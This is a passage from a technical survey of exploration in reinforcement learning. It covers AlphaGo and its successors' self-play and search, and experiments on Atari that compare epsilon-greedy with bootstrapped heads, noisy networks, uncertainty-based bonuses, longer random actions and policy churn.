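The best rival program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929. Removing the policy network, which guides the search toward promising moves, lowered the full system's rating by 813 points, more than removing the rollouts (713) or the value network (474).

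In October 2015 the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. The two also played five informal games at a faster pace, and Fan Hui won two of them. Fan Hui had chosen the time limits, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

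The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks and better training data. Its value network learned from fast games that the full AlphaGo program played using search, instead of games between policy networks. The team repeated this several times, with each stronger program producing better games to train the next. Plaat recounts that AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017.

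### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero trained entirely through this cycle. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes a program that starts with random weights and uses no human games, hand-made input features or rollouts. A single network takes in the board s and outputs the move probabilities p and the estimated result v, from −1 to +1.

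The loop has three parts:

1. *Play.* The program plays games against itself. In each position it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network, and turns the visit counts into search probabilities π. A move with 72 of 100 visits gets a π of 72%.
2. *Record.* For every position it stores the board, the search probabilities and the winner z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
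3. *Train.* It draws stored positions at random from the most recent 500,000 games and adjusts the network to match them. Then it returns to step 1 with the new network.

The training step reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second, summed over moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The third discourages large weights θ, and its constant c is different from the c in the selection rule. Suppose the search gives three moves 60%, 30% and 10%, while the network gave them 30%, 30% and 40%. The second term is then about 1.18, and it falls to 0.90 if the network matches the search exactly. If the network estimated the result at 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64.

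The loop works because the search usually plays better than the network that guides it. The network may assign a high probability to a bad move, but the search examines the replies, finds the refutation and shifts its visits to other moves. Training on the visit counts teaches the network to predict in one evaluation what the search found with 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from better priors and can look further ahead. The value estimates also improve because they are trained on games played with search, which is stronger than the network alone. In reinforcement learning, this alternation between evaluating a policy and improving it is called *policy iteration*.

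The network starts untrained, so its first games are close to random. Each game still has a winner under the rules, and that result becomes the target for every position in the game at once, whereas in Q-learning the result moves back one step at a time.

Silver and colleagues tracked what the program learned during training. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then dropped some of its favorites for previously unknown variations. At about ten hours, for instance, its favorite corner sequence included a weak move. It later abandoned this move, which an agent that stopped exploring early would have kept.

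The 2017 programs went well beyond the ones that had played Fan Hui and Lee Sedol:

| Program | Result against people | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | none reported | 5,185 |

Master used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. The team reported no games between AlphaGo Zero and people, so the evidence for its superhuman strength is indirect. It beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and Master 89–11. These margins leave little doubt, but the ratings need careful interpretation because they come mostly from games between related programs. The team included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because the ratings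 would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

Without search, the final network rated only 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points, even though the network was trained throughout to imitate it.

### AlphaZero: the same method in other games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed most of the Go-specific parts of AlphaGo Zero to create AlphaZero. AlphaZero predicts the expected outcome instead of the chance of winning, since chess games can end in draws. It does not add rotated and reflected boards to its data, because turning a chess position sideways changes its meaning. It also uses the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the scale of the exploration noise.

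In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

AlphaZero explored widely enough in self-play to find the main openings that people play. Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 most common human openings in a large online chess database, and AlphaZero had found and frequently played all of them without being shown any. This test can't show whether AlphaZero missed good openings that people also neglect.

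### MuZero: a learned model in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to know which position follows a move, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a substitute. It has three parts:

- a representation function, which turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state
- a dynamics function, which takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state
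- a prediction function, which gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state

The search runs entirely on hidden states. In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actual actions through the dynamics function for five steps, and compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with what happened and what the search recommended. The hidden state has to support these three predictions, but it need not resemble the board or the screen. MuZero is still given the legal moves for the current position, but not for the later positions it considers in the search.

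In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength with a smaller network. It could also play Atari, where the developers had no rules to write down. Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales the averages in its tree to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far. This puts them on a scale where the selection rule can combine them with the bonus. Over 57 Atari games, MuZero reached a median human-normalized score of 2,041%, against 1,921% for the previous best agent, R2D2. It trained on far more experience than DQN did.

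On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning version improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They think the search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's noisy targets. The change affected both how the agent learned and how it chose its actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration.

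### Where the randomness comes from

Go has no element of chance, so a program that always played its most visited move against a copy of itself would repeat nearly the same game. AlphaGo Zero and its successors get variety from two sources of randomness and from the changing opponent.

**Dirichlet noise.** Before each search in self-play, AlphaGo Zero mixes random numbers into the priors at the root, which is the current position:

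P(s, a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a)

The numbers η come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter, 0.03 in Go, is small, so a few moves get most of the noise and the rest get almost none. If move D, whose prior is 1%, gets a noise value of 0.4, its prior becomes 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1075, and the search will try it within about the first 30 simulations.

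If the search finds that the position after D is worth 0.2, it uses about two of its first 100 simulations on D. If the position is worth 0.7, better than after any other move, D soon collects most of the visits and the program probably plays it. The network then learns to give D a higher prior. A bad random suggestion therefore uses up a couple of simulations, whereas epsilon-greedy plays its bad random actions in the game.

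AlphaZero sets the parameter of its Dirichlet noise to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the usual number of legal moves. With 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, the formulas for the distribution imply that the noise is spread over roughly eight or nine moves in either game. The chess setting would spread it over about 60 moves in Go, and few of them would get enough noise for the search to explore them.

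**Sampling moves by visit count.** For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, AlphaGo Zero picks each move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count. In the table above, it would play A 72% of the time, B 24% and C 4%. If the favorite had a 72% share at each of these 30 moves, the chance of playing it every time would be about 1 in 19,000, so games rarely repeat. After move 30, the program plays the most visited move.

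In Atari, MuZero samples its actions throughout the game and becomes less random as training proceeds. It samples each action with probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is 1 for the first half of training, 0.5 for the next quarter and 0.25 for the last. With visit counts of 30, 15 and 5, the most-visited action's probability rises from 60% to 78% to 94%. This is the nearest counterpart to DQN's falling epsilon, but even at the highest temperature MuZero's probabilities are based on its search, whereas epsilon-greedy chooses its random actions without using the agent's estimates.

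In self-play, both players improve together, so the program keeps meeting new kinds of positions. A trick that works against a weak player stops working once the opponent has learned the answer, and the program has to find something else. The opponent is also always about equally strong, so each side wins some games and the program can learn from the results. A beginner facing a much stronger opponent would lose every game and could learn little.

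The programs differ in which versions of themselves they train against. AlphaGo drew its opponents from a pool of past versions. In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far played both sides, and a new network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 games. A network of exactly equal strength would pass that test by luck about one time in 50. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used its latest network. Earlier work had suggested that self-play might make learning swing back and forth or make a program forget old skills, but Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's progress was smooth.

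AlphaGo and its successors do not use epsilon-greedy exploration. In self-play, the later programs use search to choose moves, and randomness affects either which moves the search considers or which of its well-visited moves they play.

### Simple exploration or directed exploration?

On one view, the Go programs still explore in a simple way. The noise keeps a 25% share throughout training, regardless of what the program has learned or how familiar the position is. The selection rule is also a fixed formula. Its visit counts resemble those in directed methods, but they record how many simulations the current search has spent on a move, not how often the program has met such a position in training. The program discards these counts after each search, except in the part of the tree that it reuses for the next move.

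The other view, held by Vernade and colleagues, is that search is directed exploration inside a known model. This fits the bonus, which steers simulations toward moves that the search has examined little. Search can also follow a plan for many moves in a row, which epsilon-greedy almost never does. It can find a sacrifice that leads to an advantage ten moves later without having to play it by accident in a real game. Because the rules are exact, the positions it reaches are the ones those moves would produce in a real game.

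The second view is right about search within a single move, provided the program knows the rules. When the only uncertainty is how the game continues from the current position, more simulations reduce it, so visit counts are a sensible guide to where to search. But the Go programs do not calculate every line to the end. They rely on the value network, which may be wrong about a whole class of positions. Simulations can average out errors that differ from one position to the next, and Silver and colleagues give this as a reason why their search works well with neural networks. They cannot average out an error that all the positions share. If the network undervalues every position a good plan leads to, the search would reject the plan with high confidence after many visits, and its results would not show that the network had seen few such positions. AlphaGo's rollouts gave it a partly independent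 check on the value network, and AlphaGo Zero did not use them.

The first view is therefore right about training as a whole, because the program does not measure how uncertain its network is and cannot seek out the positions it would learn most from. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) modifies the search so that it passes the network's uncertainty due to limited data up the tree along with the values. The paper tests this on variants of Deep Sea, a small grid task in which the agent reaches the reward only by making a long series of correct moves, with no rewards along the way. The modified search solved them, while the ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero search was practically unable to, which suggests that the standard search rule does not make up for missing rewards.

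MuZero's Atari results support the same conclusion. It scored 35 times as much as the human tester on Ms. Pac-Man, but 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall, another game with very rare rewards. Like DQN, it cannot learn from rewards it never receives, and searching its learned model does not help, because the model has no data from which to predict them. The second view is much weaker here, because MuZero must learn its model instead of being given one. In other Atari games, search during play also mattered less than in Go. The trained agent played well with a single simulation, which means following its policy network directly. In Ms. Pac-Man it even learned well with six simulations per move, too few to try each of the eight actions once.

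Go lacks the difficulty that stops these methods in Montezuma's Revenge. Every game has a winner, the opponent is never far too strong, and an exact simulator lets the program check a random suggestion before acting on it. Under those conditions, undirected noise may be enough to suggest moves for the search to evaluate.

How much the noise contributes is uncertain, because the reports on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero include no tests of training without Dirichlet noise or without sampling moves by visit count. Later work suggests that the original method can be improved. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) kept the noise and the sampling but changed where games begin. Their program, Go-Exploit, stores positions from earlier games or searches and starts new games from randomly chosen ones, so that the noise and sampling affect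 play throughout the game rather than mainly near the opening. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), Go-Exploit learned from fewer games and played better than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9 by 9 Go. KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, also starts some of its training games from altered positions.

Go-Exploit picks its starting positions uniformly, without estimating which ones the network evaluates least accurately. Its gains therefore came from spreading undirected exploration more evenly over the game. It is unclear whether they would be as large in full-sized Go, since both games tested are much smaller.

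## Experiments that replace epsilon-greedy and keep the rest of the agent

DeepMind trained every version of DQN with the same epsilon-greedy schedule, so those experiments could not show how much the schedule mattered. Other researchers, several of them at DeepMind, later kept the agent's network, learning rule and amount of training, changed the rule that picks exploratory actions, and compared the scores. Few of these comparisons completely isolate the effect of the exploration rule, because a new rule often brings an extra network, a different way of acting during tests, or settings that needed tuning.

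### Softmax, Thompson sampling and a bonus for surprise

Defazio and Graepel (2014), in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, compared epsilon-greedy with softmax on a linear learner. They trained it with SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. On Seaquest, they tested a range of settings for both rules, training for 5,000 episodes per run. Epsilon-greedy did well at the usual value of 0.05 and poorly below 0.02, and still learned a reasonable policy with epsilon above 0.2. Softmax worked only at temperatures between about 0.8 and 2, and it did not match the best epsilon at any temperature.

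Defazio and Graepel plotted this comparison for only one game, but the reason they gave applies to all of them. Softmax depends on the size of the gaps between action values, and Atari games keep score on very different scales. A temperature suited to small gaps makes the agent almost always greedy in a game with large ones, and a temperature suited to large gaps makes it choose almost at random where the gaps are small. They concluded that softmax needed a separately tuned temperature for each game and each agent. Epsilon-greedy uses only the ranking of the actions, so one value of epsilon can be used for every game.

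Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, made a wider comparison with DQN itself. They tested epsilon-greedy, softmax, Thompson sampling and an exploration bonus of their own design. Their Thompson sampling used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network so that each pass gives slightly different action values. The bonus came from a second network that learned to predict a compressed version of the next screen. The agent received

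reward + β · e / (t · C)

where e is the prediction error divided by the largest error so far, t is the time step, and β and C are constants. A surprising screen therefore earned extra reward, and the extra reward faded as training went on. One version of the agent learned how to compress screens before training began, and another kept relearning it during play.

Stadie and colleagues chose 14 games that were hard for earlier agents, mostly ones where humans still did better. Each agent trained for 5 million decisions, a tenth of DQN's usual amount, and the scores are averages over three runs. They measured learning speed by the area under each learning curve. By that measure, softmax beat epsilon-greedy in 10 of the 14 games, each version of the bonus beat it in 9, and Thompson sampling beat it in 8. All the agents scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

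Stadie and colleagues concluded that bonuses gave the most consistent improvement because a bonus agent learned fastest in 7 of the 14 games (their published table shows 6). But they tested two bonus agents, which gave the method two chances to come first in each game. When each agent was compared separately with epsilon-greedy, neither bonus agent did better than softmax, which is undirected. The experiment is decent evidence that epsilon-greedy was not the best rule for these games, but weak evidence that directed exploration was the solution. Softmax also did much better here than it had for Defazio and Graepel, possibly because DQN clips rewards to between −1 and 1, which makes action values more similar across games.

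The bonus helped in Bowling and hurt in Q\*bert. In Bowling, the epsilon-greedy agent settled into a routine that knocked down six pins per frame. The prediction network soon learned to predict this outcome, so the routine stopped earning a bonus and the agent tried other release points. The bonus agents peaked at 130 and 133, against 68 for epsilon-greedy. In Q\*bert, the background changes color after the first level. The prediction network could not adapt quickly, so nearly every screen earned about the same bonus, and the agents scored about 3,300 instead of 4,600.

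### Bootstrapped DQN: one set of values for a whole episode

Thompson sampling, as Stadie and colleagues used it, draws new action values at every step. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) argued that redrawing them this often loses most of the method's benefit. An agent that has to make ten unusual moves in a row to learn something needs to follow one strategy for all ten. They called this sustained exploration *deep exploration*.

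Bootstrapped DQN has DQN's convolutional layers, followed by ten separate "heads", each of which outputs its own set of action values. At the start of an episode the agent picks one head at random and follows that head's greedy policy until the episode ends. The heads begin with different random weights, and each one learns from its own target network, so they disagree about situations the agent has rarely met and come to agree as data accumulate. If one head overrates an unexplored path, the agent will follow that path all the way whenever it picks that head.

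Osband and colleagues first tested the idea on chains of N states, in which the agent must move consistently toward the far end to earn the large reward. For any strategy that doesn't explore with this persistence, they give a lower bound on the expected learning time of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes, which is 611 episodes for 20 states and more than 500 million for 40. Bootstrapped DQN learned to handle long chains within the 2,000 episodes allowed. Two variants with the same architecture did not, one that drew a new head at every step and one that followed the majority vote of the heads.

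The gains on Atari were much smaller. The team trained the agent on 49 games for 200 million frames each and compared it with Double DQN using epsilon-greedy. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% sooner on average, but its peak scores were roughly the same. In the published table of best scores, it beat Double DQN in 24 games, lost in 24 and tied in Pong. It scored 855 in Breakout to Double DQN's 437, and 9,083 in Seaquest to Double DQN's 19,184.

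Some of the gain in speed may not come from exploration. Bootstrapped DQN kept epsilon-greedy during training, with epsilon falling to 0.01, so the experiment added persistent exploration to random actions instead of replacing them. In evaluation the agent chose each action by a vote of its heads, which Osband and colleagues found often played better than any single head.

How the heads were trained also mattered. The ten heads all send corrections back to the shared layers, which in effect raises the learning rate there, and the team normally scaled these corrections down to compensate. On the same 14 games and the same measure of learning speed that Stadie and colleagues used, the averages were:

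| Agent | Average learning speed |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy DQN, by Stadie and colleagues | 0.29 |
| Best bonus agent, by Stadie and colleagues | 0.37 |
| Epsilon-greedy DQN, by Osband and colleagues | 0.35 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.41 |
| Bootstrapped DQN without the scaling | 0.62 |

Changing the exploration rule raised the average from 0.29 to 0.37 in one laboratory's code and from 0.35 to 0.41 in the other's. The two laboratories' epsilon-greedy agents differed by almost as much. Removing the scaling, which has nothing to do with exploration, had by far the largest effect, and the unscaled agent sometimes stopped improving early, at a lower peak. Comparing exploration methods across papers is therefore close to useless unless the rest of the agent is the same.

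### Why small rewards help random exploration

Osband and colleagues suggested why the chains and the Atari games gave such different results. They wrote that in many Atari games "small rewards always indicate part of an optimal policy", and that this may be crucial to the success of epsilon-greedy. In such games, an agent does not have to find a long sequence of actions by chance, because every few steps earn a reward that Q-learning can build on.

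Breakout fits this description well, because every brick on the way through the wall earns points. Osband and colleagues also described the opposite case, a game that gives a small immediate reward for dying. An epsilon-greedy agent would quickly learn to die and would then need a long run of lucky random actions to discover that staying alive earns more. Their chains have this structure, with a modest reward that is easy to find and a larger one that is hard to find.

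They did not test the explanation, for example by measuring how often each game's rewards lead toward good play. The other experiments give it some support but also show that it is incomplete. In Bowling, every pin earns points, yet the epsilon-greedy agent of Stadie and colleagues still got stuck on a mediocre routine. In Seaquest, the player's submarine earns points for shooting but must surface now and then for air, which brings no immediate gain. Defazio and Graepel observed that epsilon-greedy exploration never produced the whole sequence of surfacing and diving again, and their agents just held down the fire button while moving back and forth. Yet Double DQN, which also used epsilon-greedy, later scored 19,184 in that game, more than twice as much as bootstrapped DQN. So a stronger learner with far more experience can do well with epsilon-greedy even in a game with a misleading reward.

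### Noise in the weights

Another way to replace epsilon-greedy is to put the randomness inside the network. Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, replaced each weight in the final layers of DQN with

w = μ + σ · ξ

where ξ is a random number and the network learns both μ and σ. The noise changes the action values, and with them the greedy action, so the agent can act greedily on the noisy values and needs no epsilon. Because σ is learned, the network can reduce the noise where it hurts and keep it where it does no harm. A change in the weights also affects behavior in many similar situations at once, which makes the exploration more consistent than a single random action.

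Fortunato and colleagues tested noisy networks on 57 games with 200 million frames each. The median human-normalized score rose from 83% to 123% for DQN, and from 132% to 172% for a version with a different output architecture. Rainbow, which combined several improvements to DQN, used noisy networks instead of epsilon-greedy.

The σ that a noisy network learns reflects the amount of noise that reduces the training loss. It need not be large in unfamiliar states, so it does not estimate the agent's uncertainty. Noisy networks are better described as a more flexible kind of undirected exploration than as a directed method, so their success does not show that an agent needs to track its own uncertainty.

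### Propagating uncertainty through the Bellman equation

A method that does track uncertainty comes from *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017). An agent may know little about an action's value because it has rarely taken the action, or because it knows little about the states that follow. The method therefore computes uncertainty in the same way as value, by passing it back from later states to earlier ones:

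u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[ u(s′, a′) ]

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which is large when the network's internal representation of the screen is unlike those it produced when the agent took the same action before. The term u is an estimate of the variance of the Q-value. The discount factor appears squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

The agent then chooses the action with the largest value of Q(s, a) + β ζ √u(s, a), where ζ is a new random number drawn from a normal distribution for each action and β sets the strength of exploration. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9. If β√u is 0.01 for both, the agent practically never takes the second. If the second action is less familiar and its β√u is 0.1, the agent takes it about 16% of the time. Epsilon-greedy would take the second action equally often in both cases.

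Most exploration bonuses add up standard deviations along a path, which overstates the uncertainty of long paths. Suppose one action leads to a single reward with a standard deviation of 1, and another leads through ten states whose rewards each have a variance of 0.1. The total reward is equally uncertain in both cases, since the ten variances add up to 1. But the ten standard deviations add up to 3.16, so an agent using that sum as its bonus would have to take the longer path ten times as often before the two bonuses were equal.

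The Atari experiment kept DQN's network, learning rate, replay memory and preprocessing, and replaced only the epsilon-greedy rule. A separate small network learned to estimate the uncertainty, and its training could not alter the layers that computed the Q-values. Each method ran three times on 57 games for 200 million frames. The n-step version below passes uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time, so the uncertainty reaches early states sooner. The bonus agent is DQN with extra reward for local uncertainty, and it still needed epsilon-greedy to perform well.

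| Exploration rule | Median human-normalized score | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 79% | 689% | 21 |
| Epsilon-greedy with exploration bonus | 77% | 473% | 24 |
| Uncertainty, one-step | 95% | 776% | 26 |
| Uncertainty, n-step | 126% | 440% | 35 |

The n-step version scored highest of the four methods in 32 of the 57 games, the one-step version in 14, the bonus agent in 7 and plain epsilon-greedy in 1, with 3 ties. The n-step version's mean fell because scores in Atlantis are large enough to dominate the mean, so the median is more informative. Directed exploration raised the number of games above human level from 21 to 35 without changing how DQN learns its Q-values. This is the best evidence in these comparisons that epsilon-greedy limited DQN's performance in ordinary games.

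The scores are the best of about 200 evaluations during training, which favors agents whose scores fluctuate. All games used the same β, but it was chosen in a parameter sweep, while epsilon-greedy kept the published DQN schedule. In the Double DQN experiments, a lower epsilon and other changes had already raised the median score considerably. Some of the advantage over epsilon-greedy, which kept taking one action in ten at random, might therefore come from making fewer pointless moves.

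### Random actions that last longer

Dabney and colleagues asked how little one has to change epsilon-greedy to improve it. Epsilon-greedy almost never does the same unusual thing several times in a row, and they changed only that. Their version, which they called εz-greedy (pronounced "easy-greedy"), works as follows:

1. If no exploratory action is in progress, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε.
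2. Otherwise, it picks an action uniformly at random and also draws a random duration n.
3. It repeats that action for the whole duration, whatever appears on the screen, and then returns to step 1.

The durations come from a zeta distribution, in which the probability of n steps is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of exploratory actions last one step, 15% last two, 6% last ten or more, and 0.6% last a hundred or more. With ε at 0.01 and 18 actions, the agent begins to hold a particular action for at least ten steps about once in 28,000 choices, or roughly once every half hour of play. Under ordinary epsilon-greedy, the chance of randomly picking that action ten times in a row is about 3 in 10^33.

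Most durations are short, so the agent mostly behaves as before, but it sometimes travels a long way. Dabney and colleagues also tried uniform and exponential distributions. The zeta distribution did best in a chain where rewards grew with distance. With short durations, the agent rarely reached the larger rewards, and with very long ones, it had no time left to use what it had learned. The method resembles a model of foraging in which an animal picks a random direction and follows it for a random time drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution.

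Defazio and Graepel had tried something similar on Seaquest in 2014, repeating each random action for a fixed number of steps, from one to six. Repeating for two steps gave a slight gain, close to the noise in their results, and longer repeats mostly gave worse scores. The zeta distribution instead varies the number of steps and keeps most repeats short.

Dabney and colleagues tested their rule on 57 Atari games with two strong agents. Rainbow trained for 200 million frames with five runs per game. R2D2, whose network remembers earlier screens, trained for 30 billion frames with three runs per game. They compared the rule with bootstrapped heads and two exploration bonuses, pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens, and random network distillation, which rewards screens on which a small network predicts badly. The last column shows the agent's average shortfall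 from human level, counting games above human level as zero.

| Agent | Median | Mean | Average shortfall from human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1,644% | 3,955% | 10.2% |
| R2D2 with random network distillation | 1,114% | 4,217% | 15.1% |
| R2D2 with bootstrapped heads | 1,662% | 3,769% | 9.6% |
| R2D2 with εz-greedy | 1,777% | 4,016% | 7.7% |
| Rainbow (noisy networks only) | 203% | 882% | 13.9% |
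| Rainbow with epsilon-greedy added | 226% | 916% | 14.3% |
| Rainbow with pseudo-counts | 173% | 667% | 15.0% |
| Rainbow with εz-greedy added | 230% | 934% | 13.0% |

Holding random actions longer improved the median slightly and reduced the shortfall more, by a quarter for R2D2. The gains came mostly from games where the agents were still below human level. The two bonuses often beat εz-greedy on the hard-exploration games but did much worse on the rest. They were unreliable even among the hard games, and Dabney and colleagues single out Private Eye, where the bonus seems to have steered the agent badly.

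Adding ordinary epsilon-greedy on top of Rainbow's noisy networks raised the median from 203% to 226%, and making the random actions last longer raised it only slightly further, to 230%. The first gain counts against the view that noisy networks had made epsilon-greedy obsolete.

The comparison with pseudo-counts is less controlled than the one within R2D2 because more changed between the agents. The pseudo-count agent had no noisy networks or separate target network and used a different learning target, and the team had tuned it for hard-exploration games.

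The improvement also depends on repeated actions carrying the agent in a consistent direction. When Dabney and colleagues randomly shuffled the effects of the two actions from state to state in Deep Sea, the small grid task with one rewarding sequence of moves, their rule did no better than epsilon-greedy. They expect it to do worse than epsilon-greedy in places such as a room full of mines, where continuing in one direction usually ends the episode.

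### Do gains on Montezuma's Revenge carry over?

By 2019, bonus methods had reached high scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but the reports used different agents, architectures and amounts of training. Many researchers still took the scores as a sign of general progress in exploration. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020) tested several bonuses, including pseudo-counts and random network distillation, in the same Rainbow agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a set of hard-exploration games and the whole Atari suite.

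Taïga and colleagues found that the bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful gain over epsilon-greedy on other games. The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than epsilon-greedy on games where exploration is easy. Researchers had tuned the bonuses for Montezuma's Revenge, but tuning them for easy games instead did not change the conclusion. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not help any of the methods on the hard games. Taïga and colleagues suggested that much of the reported progress on Montezuma's Revenge may have come from changes in architecture.

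A bonus changes the reward the agent learns to maximize, which is probably why it can hurt in an easy game. In a game where shooting enemies already leads to the best policy, looking for unusual screens takes time away from learning to shoot. The bonus also shrinks as the agent explores, which makes it hard for the Q-network to predict. Bootstrapped DQN and the uncertainty method leave the game's reward alone and use uncertainty only to choose actions. They did not show the same large losses, though nobody tested all of these methods on the same agent.

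The result supports Dabney and colleagues' suspicion that much exploration research had overfitted to a handful of games. It does not show that epsilon-greedy is good enough for hard-exploration games, where an agent may get no reward without an exploration bonus.

### Policy churn: exploration as a by-product of learning

In 2014, Defazio and Graepel suspected that the noise from large learning steps contributed far more to their agents' exploration than epsilon-greedy did. They thought epsilon-greedy mainly added jitter, which kept the agents from repeating useless actions or loops. Every comparison so far treats the epsilon-greedy agent as if it explored only through its random actions.

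In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) reported strong evidence of such an effect in deep networks. In agents such as DQN, the greedy action changed in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. DQN updates its network once every four decisions, so five updates take 20 decisions, or just over a second of play. The agent's policy therefore changes from one moment to the next, even with epsilon at zero.

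The changes are probably so frequent because the best few actions often have almost the same value. At 15 decisions a second, moving left now or a fifteenth of a second later rarely matters much. Suppose the network gives two actions values of 20.00 and 19.98. The network uses the same weights for all screens, so an update for another screen can raise the second value by 0.03 and reverse the order. Updating one screen's entries in a table of Q-values would not affect other screens, and Schaul and colleagues identified deep learning as a key factor.

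They proposed that this churn is a useful form of exploration that nobody designed, and that the random actions of epsilon-greedy matter much less than people had thought. Churn has an advantage over epsilon-greedy. It mostly swaps actions that the network considers nearly equal, so it explores plausible alternatives and seldom makes an obvious blunder. The same mechanism is why it cannot replace directed exploration, because it has no tendency to lead the agent toward unfamiliar states. (The proposal does not contradict the finding of van Hasselt and colleagues that overestimated values harm the policy, since an action can change often without its value being systematically too high.)

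If this is right, an agent that loses epsilon-greedy or gains bootstrapped heads or noisy weights still has its churn. A small difference between two rules then shows only that the added rule matters little, not that exploration matters little. Churn would also help explain why Double DQN did well with a tenth of the usual random actions and why Rainbow could do without epsilon.

### What current Atari agents use

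Most strong recent Atari agents have kept simple exploration. *Beyond the Rainbow* (2024) describes an agent that trains on a desktop computer and scores several times as high as Rainbow after the same 200 million frames. It improves the network and the learning target but keeps Rainbow's noisy networks for exploration. The Parallelised Q-Network (2024) removes the replay memory and the target network and plays many copies of the game at once, but still explores by epsilon-greedy. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model, using an entropy bonus with the same fixed strength for Atari as for its other tasks.

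These agents explore differently from DQN, but only as a side effect of other design choices. For example, an agent that plays many copies of a game in parallel collects more varied data even if every copy uses the same exploration rule. As of September 2026, practical algorithms still relied largely on local random perturbations of actions that are independent from one step to the next, according to *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026).

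### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some recent proposals try to improve undirected exploration slightly with almost no added complexity, as Dabney and colleagues did. Others return to exploration based on optimism and uncertainty and try to make it work reliably with deep networks.

*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the simplest of these experiments. It adds random noise with a mean of zero to every reward and reduces the noise over the course of training. When rewards are rare and every reward so far has been zero, every target is close to zero too, and the agent has no reason to change its behavior. Noise makes the targets differ arbitrarily from state to state, so the policy keeps shifting as the agent learns from them. In effect, the method produces policy churn on purpose.

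Ma and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the noise makes the network's outputs more varied without changing their expected average, and conclude from this that the agent's paths also vary more. The proof does not cover whether the extra variety leads to reward. In experiments, they added the noise to PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms that learn a policy directly. On simulated robots, with both frequent and rare rewards, the noisy versions consistently did better than the originals and about as well as other exploration methods. The noise does not require an additional network, which those other methods usually need.

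Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a bonus based on how much a new observation would reduce the agent's uncertainty:

bonus = ½ log( 1 + φᵀ Λ φ )

The vector φ describes the current state through a fixed set of random wave functions, and the matrix Λ summarizes all the states the agent has recorded so far. With the paper's settings, the bonus is about 0.35 for a state the agent has never seen or come near, about 0.05 after it has recorded the same state nine times, and 0.005 after 99 times. The uncertainty Bellman equation uses the same measure of unfamiliarity, φᵀΛφ, for its local term. Here, however, φ is fixed in advance instead of coming from the agent's changing network, so there is no additional network to train or tune.

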